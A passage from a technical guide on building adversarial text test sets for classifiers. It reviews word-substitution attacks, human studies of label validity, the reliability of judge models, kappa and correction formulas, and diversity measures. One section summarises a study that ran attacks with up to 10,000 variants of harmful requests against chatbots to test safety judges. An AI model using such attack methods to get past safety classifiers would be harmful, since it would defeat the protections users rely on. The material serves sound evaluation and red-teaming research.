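Automatic similarity scores did not detect this. Two of them, BERTScore and SimCSE, were between 94% and 96% for all five attacks. The sentence encoder that TextFooler and BAE use as a filter gave lower scores, about 86%, but it scored BAE highest even though BAE had the fewest valid examples.

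Five of the paper's own authors rated how well each altered version matched the original in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. They saw the two versions side by side, with the changed words marked. Changing "little enthusiasm" to "much enthusiasm" scored 1, and changing "a solid job" to "a solid labor" scored 4. The paper doesn't state how many examples were rated or which scores counted as valid. The drop is too large for these details to account for it, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

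BERTScore can give a high score to an edit that reverses a sentence's meaning. It represents each word by a vector that depends on the context, matches each word with the most similar one in the other sentence, and averages the similarities. Swapping "best" for "worst" in the sentence about Williams leaves six of its seven words unchanged. If each unchanged word scores 1 and the pair "best" and "worst" scores 0.7, the average is 6.7/7, or about 96%. In a 200-word review, the same swap would give 99.85%.

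"Best" and "worst" score as fairly similar because networks learn word vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and these two share many contexts, such as "the ___ film of the year". Sentence encoders also tend to miss antonyms. These scores measure how much two texts have in common, but the label can depend on the one word that differs. For example, TextFooler turned "This is the greatest movie ever" into "This is the worst movie ever" despite its similarity filter.

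A stricter threshold makes successful examples more likely to be valid, but it also removes most of the valid ones. Zhou and colleagues tried several thresholds on short film reviews, with GPT-4 judging validity, and averaged the results of four attacks. At the attacks' usual settings, the success rate was 86.2%, or 25.6% counting only valid examples. Requiring a sentence-encoder score of at least 0.95 reduced these rates to 4.7% and 3.5%. The valid share of the successes rose from 30% to 74%, but the attacks lost about six in seven of their valid examples.

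### When people label the text on its own

Requiring a generated example to keep its original meaning can be stricter than necessary for a test set, because the label can stay correct when the meaning changes. In one restaurant review, BAE changed "Nice atmosphere" to "Nice too" and left a complaint about the cheeseburger unchanged. The review no longer mentions the atmosphere, but its sentiment is arguably the same.

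*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* asked people directly about the labels of film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some of them altered by one of nine word-level attacks. Each of the 378 adult participants, about half of them recruited through a paid crowdsourcing site, judged five altered reviews and five unrelated originals, one at a time and in mixed order.

Participants gave the expected label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. The paper concludes that people would put 28.1% of the altered texts in a different class. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's label for 11.2% of the originals, so the alterations account for only about 17 of those 28.1 percentage points.

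The table compares these results with those of Zhou and colleagues for the four attacks that both studies covered. PWWS takes its synonyms from a dictionary, and Fast Alzantot repeatedly combines and mutates altered texts to find one that fools the classifier. The first two columns of figures come from Zhou and colleagues, and the other three from the larger study.

| Attack | Reported success | Success after check of meaning | Readers gave expected label | Meaning kept (1 to 4) | Readers suspected alteration |
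|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Fast Alzantot | 94.3% | 28.8% | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| None (original text) | – | – | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

TextFooler does very badly in one study and almost as well as real text in the other, probably mostly because the raters were asked different questions. When participants in the larger study compared altered texts with their originals, they gave TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for keeping the meaning, although readers usually gave its texts the expected label. Zhou and colleagues' raters also saw the changed words marked, which would draw attention to small shifts in meaning. The label figures are the relevant ones for testing a sentiment classifier, but the stricter figures on meaning are probably a better guide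 for fact-checking or inference, where small changes in meaning often change the label.

Readers gave BAE's texts the expected label 55.4% of the time, close to the 50% that guessing would give. Either reversed sentiment or unclear writing could explain this result. If BAE had cleanly reversed the sentiment of 43% of its texts, readers would give the expected label about 55% of the time, assuming they judged all the texts as reliably as the originals. They would also do so if no label had changed but 86% of the texts had become so unclear that readers guessed. The questionnaire offered only "positive" and "negative", so its results fit either explanation. A "cannot tell" option, like the one Xu and colleagues used, would help to distinguish them.

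### Changed labels and divided votes

Collecting several judgements of each text also separates examples that have lost their label from those that read unnaturally. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) did this to build AdvGLUE, a robustness benchmark that covers sentiment, duplicate questions and three inference tasks. Crowd workers first practised on 20 ordinary examples, and only those who got at least 85% right could continue. Five workers then labelled each altered text, which entered the benchmark only if at least four of them agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

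The paper reports that only about 10% of the generated examples met this standard, but automatic filters had removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them. These filters dropped examples that didn't fool all three of the classifiers used in the attacks, and word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed. Of the examples that people read, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed, and another 20% to 30% failed because the workers agreed on a different label. The workers accepted the remaining 30% to 50%, a much larger share than the overall 10%.

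Ambiguous labels were somewhat more common than changed ones, but keeping only examples that fooled all three classifiers may have raised the number of changed labels. If an edit changes "best" to "worst", every competent classifier will change its answer, and the example will look like an unusually powerful attack.

Workers agreed only weakly before the human filtering. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.11 to 0.38 across the five tasks. It was bound to rise in the final selection, where it ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, because the filter had removed the texts on which votes were divided.

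TextBugger, which misspells words (for instance, "fo01ish" for "foolish"), produced the examples with the clearest labels. On the largest inference task, kappa before filtering was 0.53 for TextBugger and 0.24 for TextFooler. TextBugger also produced an example that passed every check for 8.9% of the correctly classified seeds, compared with 1.6% for TextFooler. Obviously unnatural text can still make a valid test if readers can recover the original word, as they can with "fo01ish" but not when "many" has replaced "some".

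### How suspicious readers are

Participants in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the originals. When they knew how many words had changed, they correctly identified 52.4% of the changed words. They suspected 86.8% of the adversarial texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, not far above the rate for originals.

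The paper also reports that participants were, surprisingly, *less* suspicious of texts with grammar errors, but this may be due to a coding mistake. The questionnaire asked whether each text "respects" grammar rules, so "yes" means that it has no errors. If the analysis treated "yes" as a report of errors, the result is reversed, and participants suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found correct. The same mistake would explain why people apparently reported fewer errors in heavily altered texts while an automatic grammar checker found more.

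A yes-or-no question also hides differences of degree. One attack changed "graced with the kind of social texture" to "gaced with the kind of social texture", which could be a person's typo. Another changed "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies", which few people would write. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) therefore used a five-point scale, from 1 (the reader was very confident that a person had written the text with no computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer had altered it).

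In 3,715 ratings of how suspicious a text seemed, film reviews altered by four attacks averaged 2.42 and the originals 2.05. BAE's texts were rated the most suspicious, at 2.68, followed by those of an attack that adds typos, at 2.55. TextFooler's texts averaged 2.24.

How many texts count as suspicious depends on the cut-off:

| Scores that count as suspicious | Altered texts | Originals | Difference |
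|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 17% | 10 points |
| 2 to 5 | 71% | 61% | 10 points |

Tonni and colleagues prefer the looser cut-off because it brings their result closer to the earlier study's 60.3%. But it also counts 61% of the originals as suspicious, compared with 21.4% in that study. Their readers were much worse at telling altered texts from originals, with a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 39. The earlier questionnaire asked about grammar and clarity just before it asked about alteration, which may have prompted people to look for flaws and so widened the gap. BAE's texts also raised less suspicion than TextFooler's in the earlier study, the reverse of what Tonni and colleagues found.

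Individual readers also differ. Three people rated each of 315 texts, and all three gave the same score to only 43. Expectations had a smaller effect. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group that most of the texts were altered, which was true, the mean score for all texts rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the attacks ranked in the same order. A suspicion rate therefore means little without a comparison with real texts that the same people rated under the same instructions.

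Similarity scores can't replace these ratings. Tonni and colleagues compared eleven automatic measures with readers' suspicion, and the strongest correlation was only −0.14. A model trained on the ratings was more useful. They added it to TextFooler as an extra filter and tested it on 23 reviews for which the ordinary output looked especially suspicious. For 18 of the 23, readers judged the filtered version more likely to be human-written than the ordinary one.

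### Word substitution in 2026

Newer word-substitution attacks still have these faults. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, present an attack that needs only the classifier's answers and relatively few queries. They define two measures of quality, both of which use GPT-4o as the judge:

- **Consistency rate:** the share of adversarial texts to which GPT-4o assigns the original label.
- **Fully understood rate:** the share of adversarial texts that GPT-4o classifies as "fully understood".

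On news topics, LBA had a consistency rate of 87.4% but a fully understood rate of 15.5%, so most of the examples apparently kept their labels but were hard to follow. On short film reviews, the rates were 66.2% and 38.0%. The paper gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the original texts (89.4% for news and 91.5% for the short reviews) but not how many of them GPT-4o fully understood, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from the attack.

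In a separate check, ten volunteers labelled 50 examples from each of five attacks on short film reviews, and did the same for long IMDB reviews. They gave the expected label to 70.4% of LBA's short reviews and 90.6% of its long ones. For the other four attacks, the range was 62.8% to 67.5% on short reviews and 64.4% to 88.6% on long ones. Writers usually express their opinion several times in a long review, so one bad substitution is less likely to change the label.

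LBA did best in both comparisons, but its result on short reviews is close to the 71.9% average for the nine older attacks in the 378-person study. This comparison is rough because the texts and readers differed, but it gives little sign that word substitution has become much better at preserving labels.

### Whether naturalness matters

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial text has to look natural, and Tonni and colleagues describe both positions. Chen, Gao and colleagues argue that it doesn't always have to. They give the example of someone trying to get an offensive message past a web filter, who can use odd spelling as long as readers still understand the insult.

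The opposing argument is that unnatural writing matters when text has to convince someone after it passes the filter. A phishing email must look plausible to its recipient, and standard security advice is to watch for errors and clumsy writing. A fake product review must also look plausible to shoppers. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* gives the example of a fake news story in which an attack introduced the name "Donald Hobo". The altered story got past the detector, but most readers would recognize it as fake from the name.

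The two sides mostly describe different attackers. Someone sending abuse needs readers to understand the text, while a scammer needs them to trust it. In both cases, the altered text must keep its true label. For example, an abusive message that gets through the filter has still failed if it no longer offends anyone.

Many testers want to know how a classifier handles ordinary users, not attackers. They need text that someone might plausibly write, whether or not it is well written. Real reviews contain typos and strange phrases, and readers in the 378-person study were suspicious of about a fifth of the genuine ones. A filter that accepts only polished text would remove some of the most realistic tests.

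### Text that current models write freely

The human ratings above are almost entirely for edits to existing text, mostly word substitutions. AdvGLUE also included some whole-sentence paraphrases, but they came from older, much weaker models. None of these studies had independent readers judge text written freely by a 2025 or 2026 model, so their percentages can't be used as estimates for such text.

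The closest evidence is limited. *From Insight to Exploit* inspected rewrites by hand and found that many from the simpler version of its attack on spam filters kept only fragments of the original, although a judge model had rated them as very similar. It doesn't report how many. The earlier validity checks on TestAug and *AgentPolicyForge* can't substitute for that count, because TestAug's cases came from GPT-3 and the *AgentPolicyForge* reviewers saw only cases that a person had already approved.

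Current models probably produce a different mix of errors than word substitution does. They write fluently, so clumsy wording and bad grammar should be much rarer, but changed labels may be just as common, as the softened hateful comments in the section on rewriting suggest. Changed labels are also harder to notice in fluent text, because nothing in a well-written softened comment shows that it used to be abusive, whereas a phrase like "screen toil" is visibly odd. A team that uses freely written tests should therefore measure label validity on a sample of its own tests, and shouldn't treat fluency as evidence that the labels are right.

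## Checking labels with people and with models

To learn how many generated texts have the right label, a team needs people to read some of them and assign their own labels. A judge model, which decides whether a text has its expected label, can check far more texts than people can. But its decisions are useful only if the team knows how often they are wrong, and measuring that also takes human labels.

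### Collecting human labels

A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Write the labelling rules and try them on a small batch full of hard cases. Rewrite any rule that people interpret differently.
2. Mix the generated texts with real ones and shuffle them. Show annotators only the text, without its seed, its expected label or the classifier's answer.
3. Let annotators choose any label the classifier can give, or "ambiguous".
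4. Have three to five people label each text independently.
5. Measure how well they agree.
6. Settle disputed texts by a rule chosen before labelling began.

The first batch should include hard cases, because changing a rule later can force people to relabel everything. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends such a pilot, and found that about a third of the papers that introduced human-labelled text datasets reported no measure of label quality. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* found that readers reject some labels even on unaltered text, so the real texts in step 2 provide a baseline.

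*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used much of this procedure for a classifier that detects whether the last sentence of a story passage introduces an injury. Annotators had to correctly label ten passages with known answers, and did not know where later passages came from. Two people labelled each test passage, and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements. The two disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary passages but on 10.2% of passages that someone had edited to fool the classifier. Part of this difference arose because only 2.4% of the ordinary passages contained an injury, so most were easy. Still, a team that has only tried its procedure on ordinary text should expect far more disagreements on adversarial text.

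The same study shows why the "ambiguous" option matters. Annotators could normally answer "Unsure", but a misunderstanding with a supplier removed that option for the test set, and annotators labelled many borderline passages as injuries. In one test passage, a man promises to text something about the weather if he manages to wound someone, and the last sentence is a text from him about snow. Because annotators had to choose, a classifier that misses this hint appears to have made a plain error.

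Annotators can disagree about many of the texts. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) examined photographs that people had submitted to fool image classifiers. It counted a label as clearly right or wrong only if at least 66% of raters said so, and 61.5% of the items met that standard. A team with five votes per text could require four matching votes, as AdvGLUE did. Before removing disputed texts, the team should find out why people disagreed. An unclear rule can be fixed, and removing every disputed text may make the set less varied. Texts that are still ambiguous can go into a separate file with their votes, and should not count as classifier failures. If the annotators agree on a label other than the expected one, the team can keep the text under the new label, but it may no longer test the intended capability.

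### What Cohen's kappa measures

Two annotators can agree often just because one label is common. If each of them calls 95% of texts negative at random, they will agree about 90% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of texts on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. To get p_e, multiply the two annotators' rates of using each label and add up the products.

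Suppose two people label 100 hotel reviews from the negation tests specified earlier. In the first column below, half of the reviews deny praise and half deny a complaint. In the second, all the reviews deny praise, so all should be negative. In both cases, the annotators disagree on ten reviews, and each annotator labels five of those ten positive.

| | Mixed labels expected | Only "negative" expected |
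|---|---|---|
| Both say negative | 45 | 90 |
| Both say positive | 45 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| p_o | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| p_e | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 |
| κ | 0.80 | −0.05 |

Raw agreement is the same, but in the second column the annotators never agree that a text is positive, so there is no evidence that they can recognise the exceptions. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) reports a real case in which two experts agreed 98.99% of the time on whether a rare tag applied, with a kappa of nearly zero. A team should therefore shuffle tests with different expected labels together before annotation and report raw agreement alongside kappa.

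Many papers call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", following a scale from 1977. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* describes such boundaries as arbitrary. Kappa also measures only how consistently annotators label, so it can be high even when they all miss the same irony and choose the wrong label.

### Which model should be the judge

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (*Truth or Twist?*, 2025) compared judge models on counterfactuals. Five open models from 2024, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3, wrote the counterfactuals. Each used two prompting methods, one that picks out a text's key words before editing and one that first looks for the underlying features those words express. The texts came from three standard datasets covering news topics, film-review sentiment (SST-2) and inference (SNLI).

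The 15 judges included the generator itself, other models from its family, and distilled models, which have the generator's architecture but learned from a stronger model's output. The rest were unrelated to the generator, and two of these, BERT and RoBERTa, had extra training (fine-tuning) on the dataset in question. Ninety native English speakers supplied the reference labels for 45 texts from each combination of generator, method and dataset. The comparison used the label flip rate, the share of edits that changed the true label.

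Unrelated judges without fine-tuning matched people best. They came closest to the human figure 2.17 times as often as they came furthest from it, compared with 0.83 times for distilled models and 0.54 times for fine-tuned ones. Doing well on unedited text was a poor guide to agreement with people. The fine-tuned BERT scored highest of all 15 judges on unedited news but was often the furthest from people on edited news. It usually reported far fewer changed labels than people did, perhaps because it relied on words that the edits had left in place. A classifier trained on the target's own data is a particularly bad judge because it may share the shortcuts that the test is supposed to expose.

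Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. That average appears to use whichever judge came closest in each combination, so a team that had to choose one judge in advance would probably do worse. Judges usually undercounted changed labels on news and inference and overcounted them on film reviews. For example, people found that 62% of one set of film-review edits had changed the label, compared with 86% according to the model that wrote them.

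The human labels used as the reference are uncertain. The annotators' kappa was 0.55, which would mean agreeing about 78% of the time if the two labels were equally common. When no label had a majority, the researchers chose one themselves. With 45 texts, a flip rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Two judgements for every text would take 2,700, but ninety people labelling 15 texts each would supply 1,350, so some people must have labelled more texts or some texts must have received fewer than two judgements.

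The inference results are the hardest to believe. People reported that all 450 SNLI edits had changed the label, while the judges' figures ranged from about 38% to 86%. Wang and colleagues suggest that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. The instructions may also have confused them by describing the texts as "explanations" of a model's behaviour. Human error therefore accounts for some of the 22.78 points. But comparing overall rates hides disagreements that cancel out, since a judge could match the human rate while choosing different texts. The finding still supports using an unrelated judge, which fits the earlier evidence that related models tend to make the same mistakes.

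A model judge's agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside people's agreement with each other, but similar kappas don't make the judge and a person interchangeable. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. One question asked what happened to the chatbot's original claim and had four possible answers. Kappa on this question was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. Yet when the two people agreed, the judge gave the same answer as them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four answers into two raised this to 85.2%, so most of the disagreement was over the finer distinctions.

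### When the validity check is what failed

If a rewrite changes the classifier's answer but a second model rates the meaning as unchanged, one of the two models is wrong. The attack always counts the error as the classifier's. Morris (2020) objected to this in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. The paper calls a rewrite a first-order adversarial example if the checking model is right and the classifier is wrong, and a second-order one if the checking model is wrong, whatever the classifier does. In the paper's example, the premise is that two bearded men sit side by side, and an edit changes the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly changes its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but the checking model, a sentence encoder, still scores the two hypotheses as similar, so the attack would record a classifier error.

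Morris measured how easily similarity checks fail by replacing at least three words in a text with antonyms and counting how often the similarity score stayed above a threshold. A separate attack replaced words with synonyms to fool nine classifiers. At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris concludes that most adversarial examples may be real classifier errors.

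That conclusion is doubtful. The experiment compares how often two different searches succeed, but doesn't measure what share of the labels in either search's output are wrong. Nobody checked whether the synonym attack's successful examples had kept their meaning, and when Zhou and colleagues had people check the output of similar attacks, most of it had not. In the more useful comparison between checks, the sentence encoder separated the two kinds of example better than BERTScore did for all nine classifiers.

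The underlying argument applies to any automatic check, including TestAug's trained filter and Zhou and colleagues' validity scorer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that it also applies to current models that judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open chatbots, using 100 harmful requests. People rated 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful.

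Four other safety judges then labelled a balanced selection of 2,746 replies, on which guessing would give 50%. The paper gives two figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%. Adjusting the threshold for calling a reply harmful did not solve the problem. Combining judges did not solve it either, because for several kinds of request they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

These figures probably understate how well the judges would do on all replies. People labelled only replies that the first judge had flagged, so the sample left out the obvious refusals, and every harmless reply in it was one the first judge had misclassified. The four judges were also small specialised models, and the study tested no frontier model. But a filtered adversarial test set goes through a similar selection. If a search keeps only texts that pass a judge, any wrong labels that remain are ones that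 judge missed, and a similar second judge may miss them too.

Trying more variants of a request makes this problem worse. One attack in the study tried up to 10,000 variants of each request, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but it fell to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really were harmful.

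Some teams use agreement among judges to select reliable labels. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), Jeon, Medler and colleagues had seven safety judges vote on about 563,000 replies, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.23. Keeping only the replies with no harmful votes or at least five raised kappa to about 0.8 and removed 45% of the data. Any filter that removes replies the judges disagreed on will raise kappa, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are right.

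A judge may also define a label differently from the tester. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that safety judges generally used their own boundary between safe and unsafe even when instructed to use another. A team whose toxicity rules are unusually strict or lenient should therefore test a judge on cases near the team's own boundary.

### Correcting for a judge's known errors

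If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can estimate the true share of valid examples from the judge's count. Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of valid examples that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of invalid examples that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the fact that the accepted examples are a mixture of correctly accepted valid ones and wrongly accepted invalid ones:

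observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 accepts 40% of the examples. The true share of valid examples is (0.4 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Out of 1,000 examples, about 286 are valid, and the judge accepts 257 of them. It also accepts 143 of the 714 invalid ones, so more than a third of the 400 accepted examples have a bad label. The correction gives a better estimate of the valid share, but it doesn't identify which accepted examples are invalid, so they remain in the test set.

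The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because the team measures sensitivity and specificity on a limited number of human-labelled texts, called the calibration set. With 100 valid and 100 invalid texts in that set and 1,000 judged examples, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 38%. If people labelled 200 random examples and the team ignored the judge, the interval would be narrower, about 22% to 35%.

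To beat this simple alternative, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least about 85%, even with unlimited judged examples and a true rate near one half, where the judge helps most. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers and found none good enough, although one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

The correction becomes unreliable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. Such a judge accepts valid and invalid examples at nearly the same rate, so the correction divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies small errors.

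The formula also assumes that the judge errs equally often on the calibration set and on the texts under test, which is risky with adversarial text. If the judge's specificity is 0.8 on ordinary calibration text but 0.65 on adversarial text, a 40% acceptance rate means that 9% of the examples are valid, not 29%. At a specificity of 0.5, the formula gives a negative share, which is a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong.

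Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a comparison can be reversed when a judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. Two models answered biology questions, and one was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge's raw scores put that model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The correction increased the bias because the judge was much worse at assessing one model's answers than the other's. The same could happen to a team that compares the validity of two generators' tests. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates separately for each model before using one set for both, and making a weaker claim if they differ.

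### Dividing the work

Before a judge is used for filtering, it should pass a test on human-labelled texts from the same generator and kind of search. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) required a candidate judge to have a kappa of at least 0.70 and a false-positive rate of at most 15% on each of two sets, with these thresholds set in advance. Annotators labelled the second set only after the judge's instructions were final, so the researchers couldn't tune the instructions to it. Each set had only 30 texts, so a few unusual ones could have decided whether a judge passed.

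*AltRA-Test* (2026) is a more formal check. It repeatedly draws groups of human labels, replaces one person's label in each group with the judge's, and tests whether agreement within the groups falls by more than a set margin. About 100 texts are often enough. A judge that passes agrees with people about as well as another annotator would, so its labels are still only as reliable as the annotators' labels.

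A judge that passes can sort the candidates. It should label each text several times without seeing the expected label, because the consistency of its labels helps indicate how reliable they are. In *CompOrca* (2026), a judge voted five times on whether a response had complied with a request. When all five votes agreed, people who hadn't seen the votes reached the same answer about 97% of the time. People agreed with the majority only 45% of the time when one vote was for "non-compliant", and 39% when two were, so a majority vote was worse than a coin flip on those texts. The data were not adversarial, so unanimous votes on adversarial text deserve less trust.

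The work could then divide as follows:

| Texts | Judge model | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All votes give a label other than the expected one | Sets them aside | Check a random sample for valid tests that the judge rejected |
| Votes are split | Flags them | Label them, or leave them out if time is short |
| All votes give the expected label, and the classifier is wrong | Passes them on | Label every one |
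| All votes give the expected label, and the classifier is right | Passes them on | Label a random sample |

The apparent failures need the most human attention because bad labels are most common there, as they are among unchecked rewrites. Checking the sample of apparent passes can reveal missed changes of meaning. If the annotators can't label every apparent failure, they should label a random sample of those too and report how many they checked.

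A model can help find doubtful human labels, but it can't replace a second annotator. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a model for the second reading and sent the cases where the model and the annotator disagreed to a human adjudicator. The paper did not count their agreement as independent evidence, because the model might fail in the same ways as the judges under study.

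## Measuring and increasing the diversity of a generated set

A generated set can have correct labels throughout and still test very little, because its texts may all repeat one idea. Texts can differ in wording, syntax, topic and the type of failure they expose, and a set can do well on one of these and badly on another. Here are two invented sets of negative reviews for the hotel classifier:

| The "never" set | The "clean" set |
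|---|---|
| The staff were never helpful. | The room was not clean. |
| Breakfast never tasted fresh. | The room used to be clean. |
| I never felt safe walking back. | The room was as clean as a stable. |
| Never once did our shower run hot. | I thought the room was clean until I looked. |

The reviews in the "never" set cover four topics and repeat only the word "never". But all four use that word to negate praise, so a developer who fixed the classifier's handling of "never" would probably fix all four failures. The reviews in the "clean" set share one topic and much of their wording, but they cancel the praise in four ways: negation, a change over time, irony and a corrected opinion. A classifier that handles negation could still fail on the other three reviews. The "clean" set can therefore expose more types of failure, although the usual measures of diversity rate the "never" set as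 more diverse.

### Wording

The simplest measure is distinct-n, which goes back to Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They were working on chat systems that answered "I don't know" to almost anything. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

distinct-n = number of different n-grams in the set / total number of n-grams in the set.

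For single words, the "never" set scores 19/22, or 0.86, and the "clean" set 15/28, or 0.54. For pairs of words, the scores are 1.00 and 0.79.

Self-BLEU, which the chatbot experiments used to measure repetition, comes from *Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators. It applies the BLEU overlap score to every text in a set. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) defines it for a set S as

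Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ BLEU(s, the rest of S), summed over every text s in S.

The calculation compares every text with every other text. For 10,000 texts, that is about 100 million comparisons, so a tester may have to score a random sample instead.

Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) used a variant of distinct-n that adds the scores for n from 1 to 4, so the maximum is 4. News articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04. Self-BLEU depends much less on text length, but it tends to rise with the number of texts, since each text has more others to match. The scores of two sets are comparable only if the sets contain similar numbers of texts of similar length.

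A rich vocabulary within each text doesn't show that the texts differ from one another. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared 120 essays by four versions of ChatGPT with 240 essays by people, all on the same question. The ChatGPT essays scored higher on all six measures, which included the number of different words and the spacing between repetitions. But each measure was calculated on one essay at a time, so 120 essays that made the same argument could have scored just as well.

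Measures of wording also miss shared meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write sets of replies with either similar or different content, always in varied wording. In one set, the replies to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" were "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three other ways of saying that nothing had happened. Distinct-n was poor at distinguishing such sets from those with different content. Neural similarity models did better, and human raters did much better still. But raters tended to give varied sets low diversity scores if the replies were of poor quality, and they found it hard to judge more than ten replies at once.

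### Syntax, and what TestAug gained

A program can measure syntactic diversity by replacing each word with its part of speech and looking for repeated patterns. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* finds this repetition with an ordinary file-compression program, which shrinks repetitive sequences more than varied ones. Of the scores in that study, this one showed the most differences between model-written and human-written news summaries.

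Yang and colleagues counted dependency paths when they compared TestAug with human-written templates, using 100 sentences per test from each. A parser links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, and a path is the sequence of parts of speech along those links, such as noun–verb–noun in "I love chicken".

| Task | Self-BLEU, TestAug | Self-BLEU, templates | Paths, TestAug | Paths, templates |
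|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.634 | 0.853 | 480 | 84 |
| Duplicate questions | 0.627 | 0.775 | 418 | 117 |
| Inference | 0.430 | 0.454 | 210 | 116 |

TestAug's sentences were more varied on both measures, but the gain in wording was small for inference. The inference templates came from a different collection and already had fairly varied wording, so GPT-3 had less to add. GPT-3 still nearly doubled the number of paths. The paper describes these numbers as averages per test case, but a short sentence can't contain 480 different paths, so they must cover many sentences. Neither measure shows whether GPT-3's sentences exposed new types of failure.

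### Embedding distance and the Vendi score

Measures of topic usually rely on embeddings, the vectors with which a sentence encoder represents meaning. Mean embedding distance is the average of

1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

over all pairs of texts x and x′, where φ(x) is the embedding of x. This average soon approaches its ceiling. Suppose that a large set consists of k equal groups, with identical texts inside each group and unrelated texts in different groups. The mean distance is then about 1 − 1/k, which is 0.50 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight. Going from four kinds of text to eight hardly changes it.

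Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem by estimating the effective number of different items in a set. The calculation has three steps:

1. Make a table K of the similarity between every pair of the n texts, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.
2. Divide K by n and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These numbers add up to 1 and describe how the set divides among independent directions of variation.
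3. Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), counting 0 log 0 as 0.

If a set consists of two pairs of identical sentences, with no similarity between the pairs, the rows of K are (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Dividing by four gives each pair a two-by-two block of quarters with eigenvalues ½ and 0, so the whole table has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0. The sum in step 3 is −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2. The Vendi score is therefore exp(log 2) = 2, the same as for two completely different sentences. In the example with k equal groups, the score is k, so it doubles when the number of groups doubles.

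The Vendi score doesn't measure quality, and Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a measure that does. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that a random collection of sentences can look very diverse. A tester should therefore remove invalid texts before measuring diversity, because otherwise a generator can raise its score by producing texts that don't fit the description.

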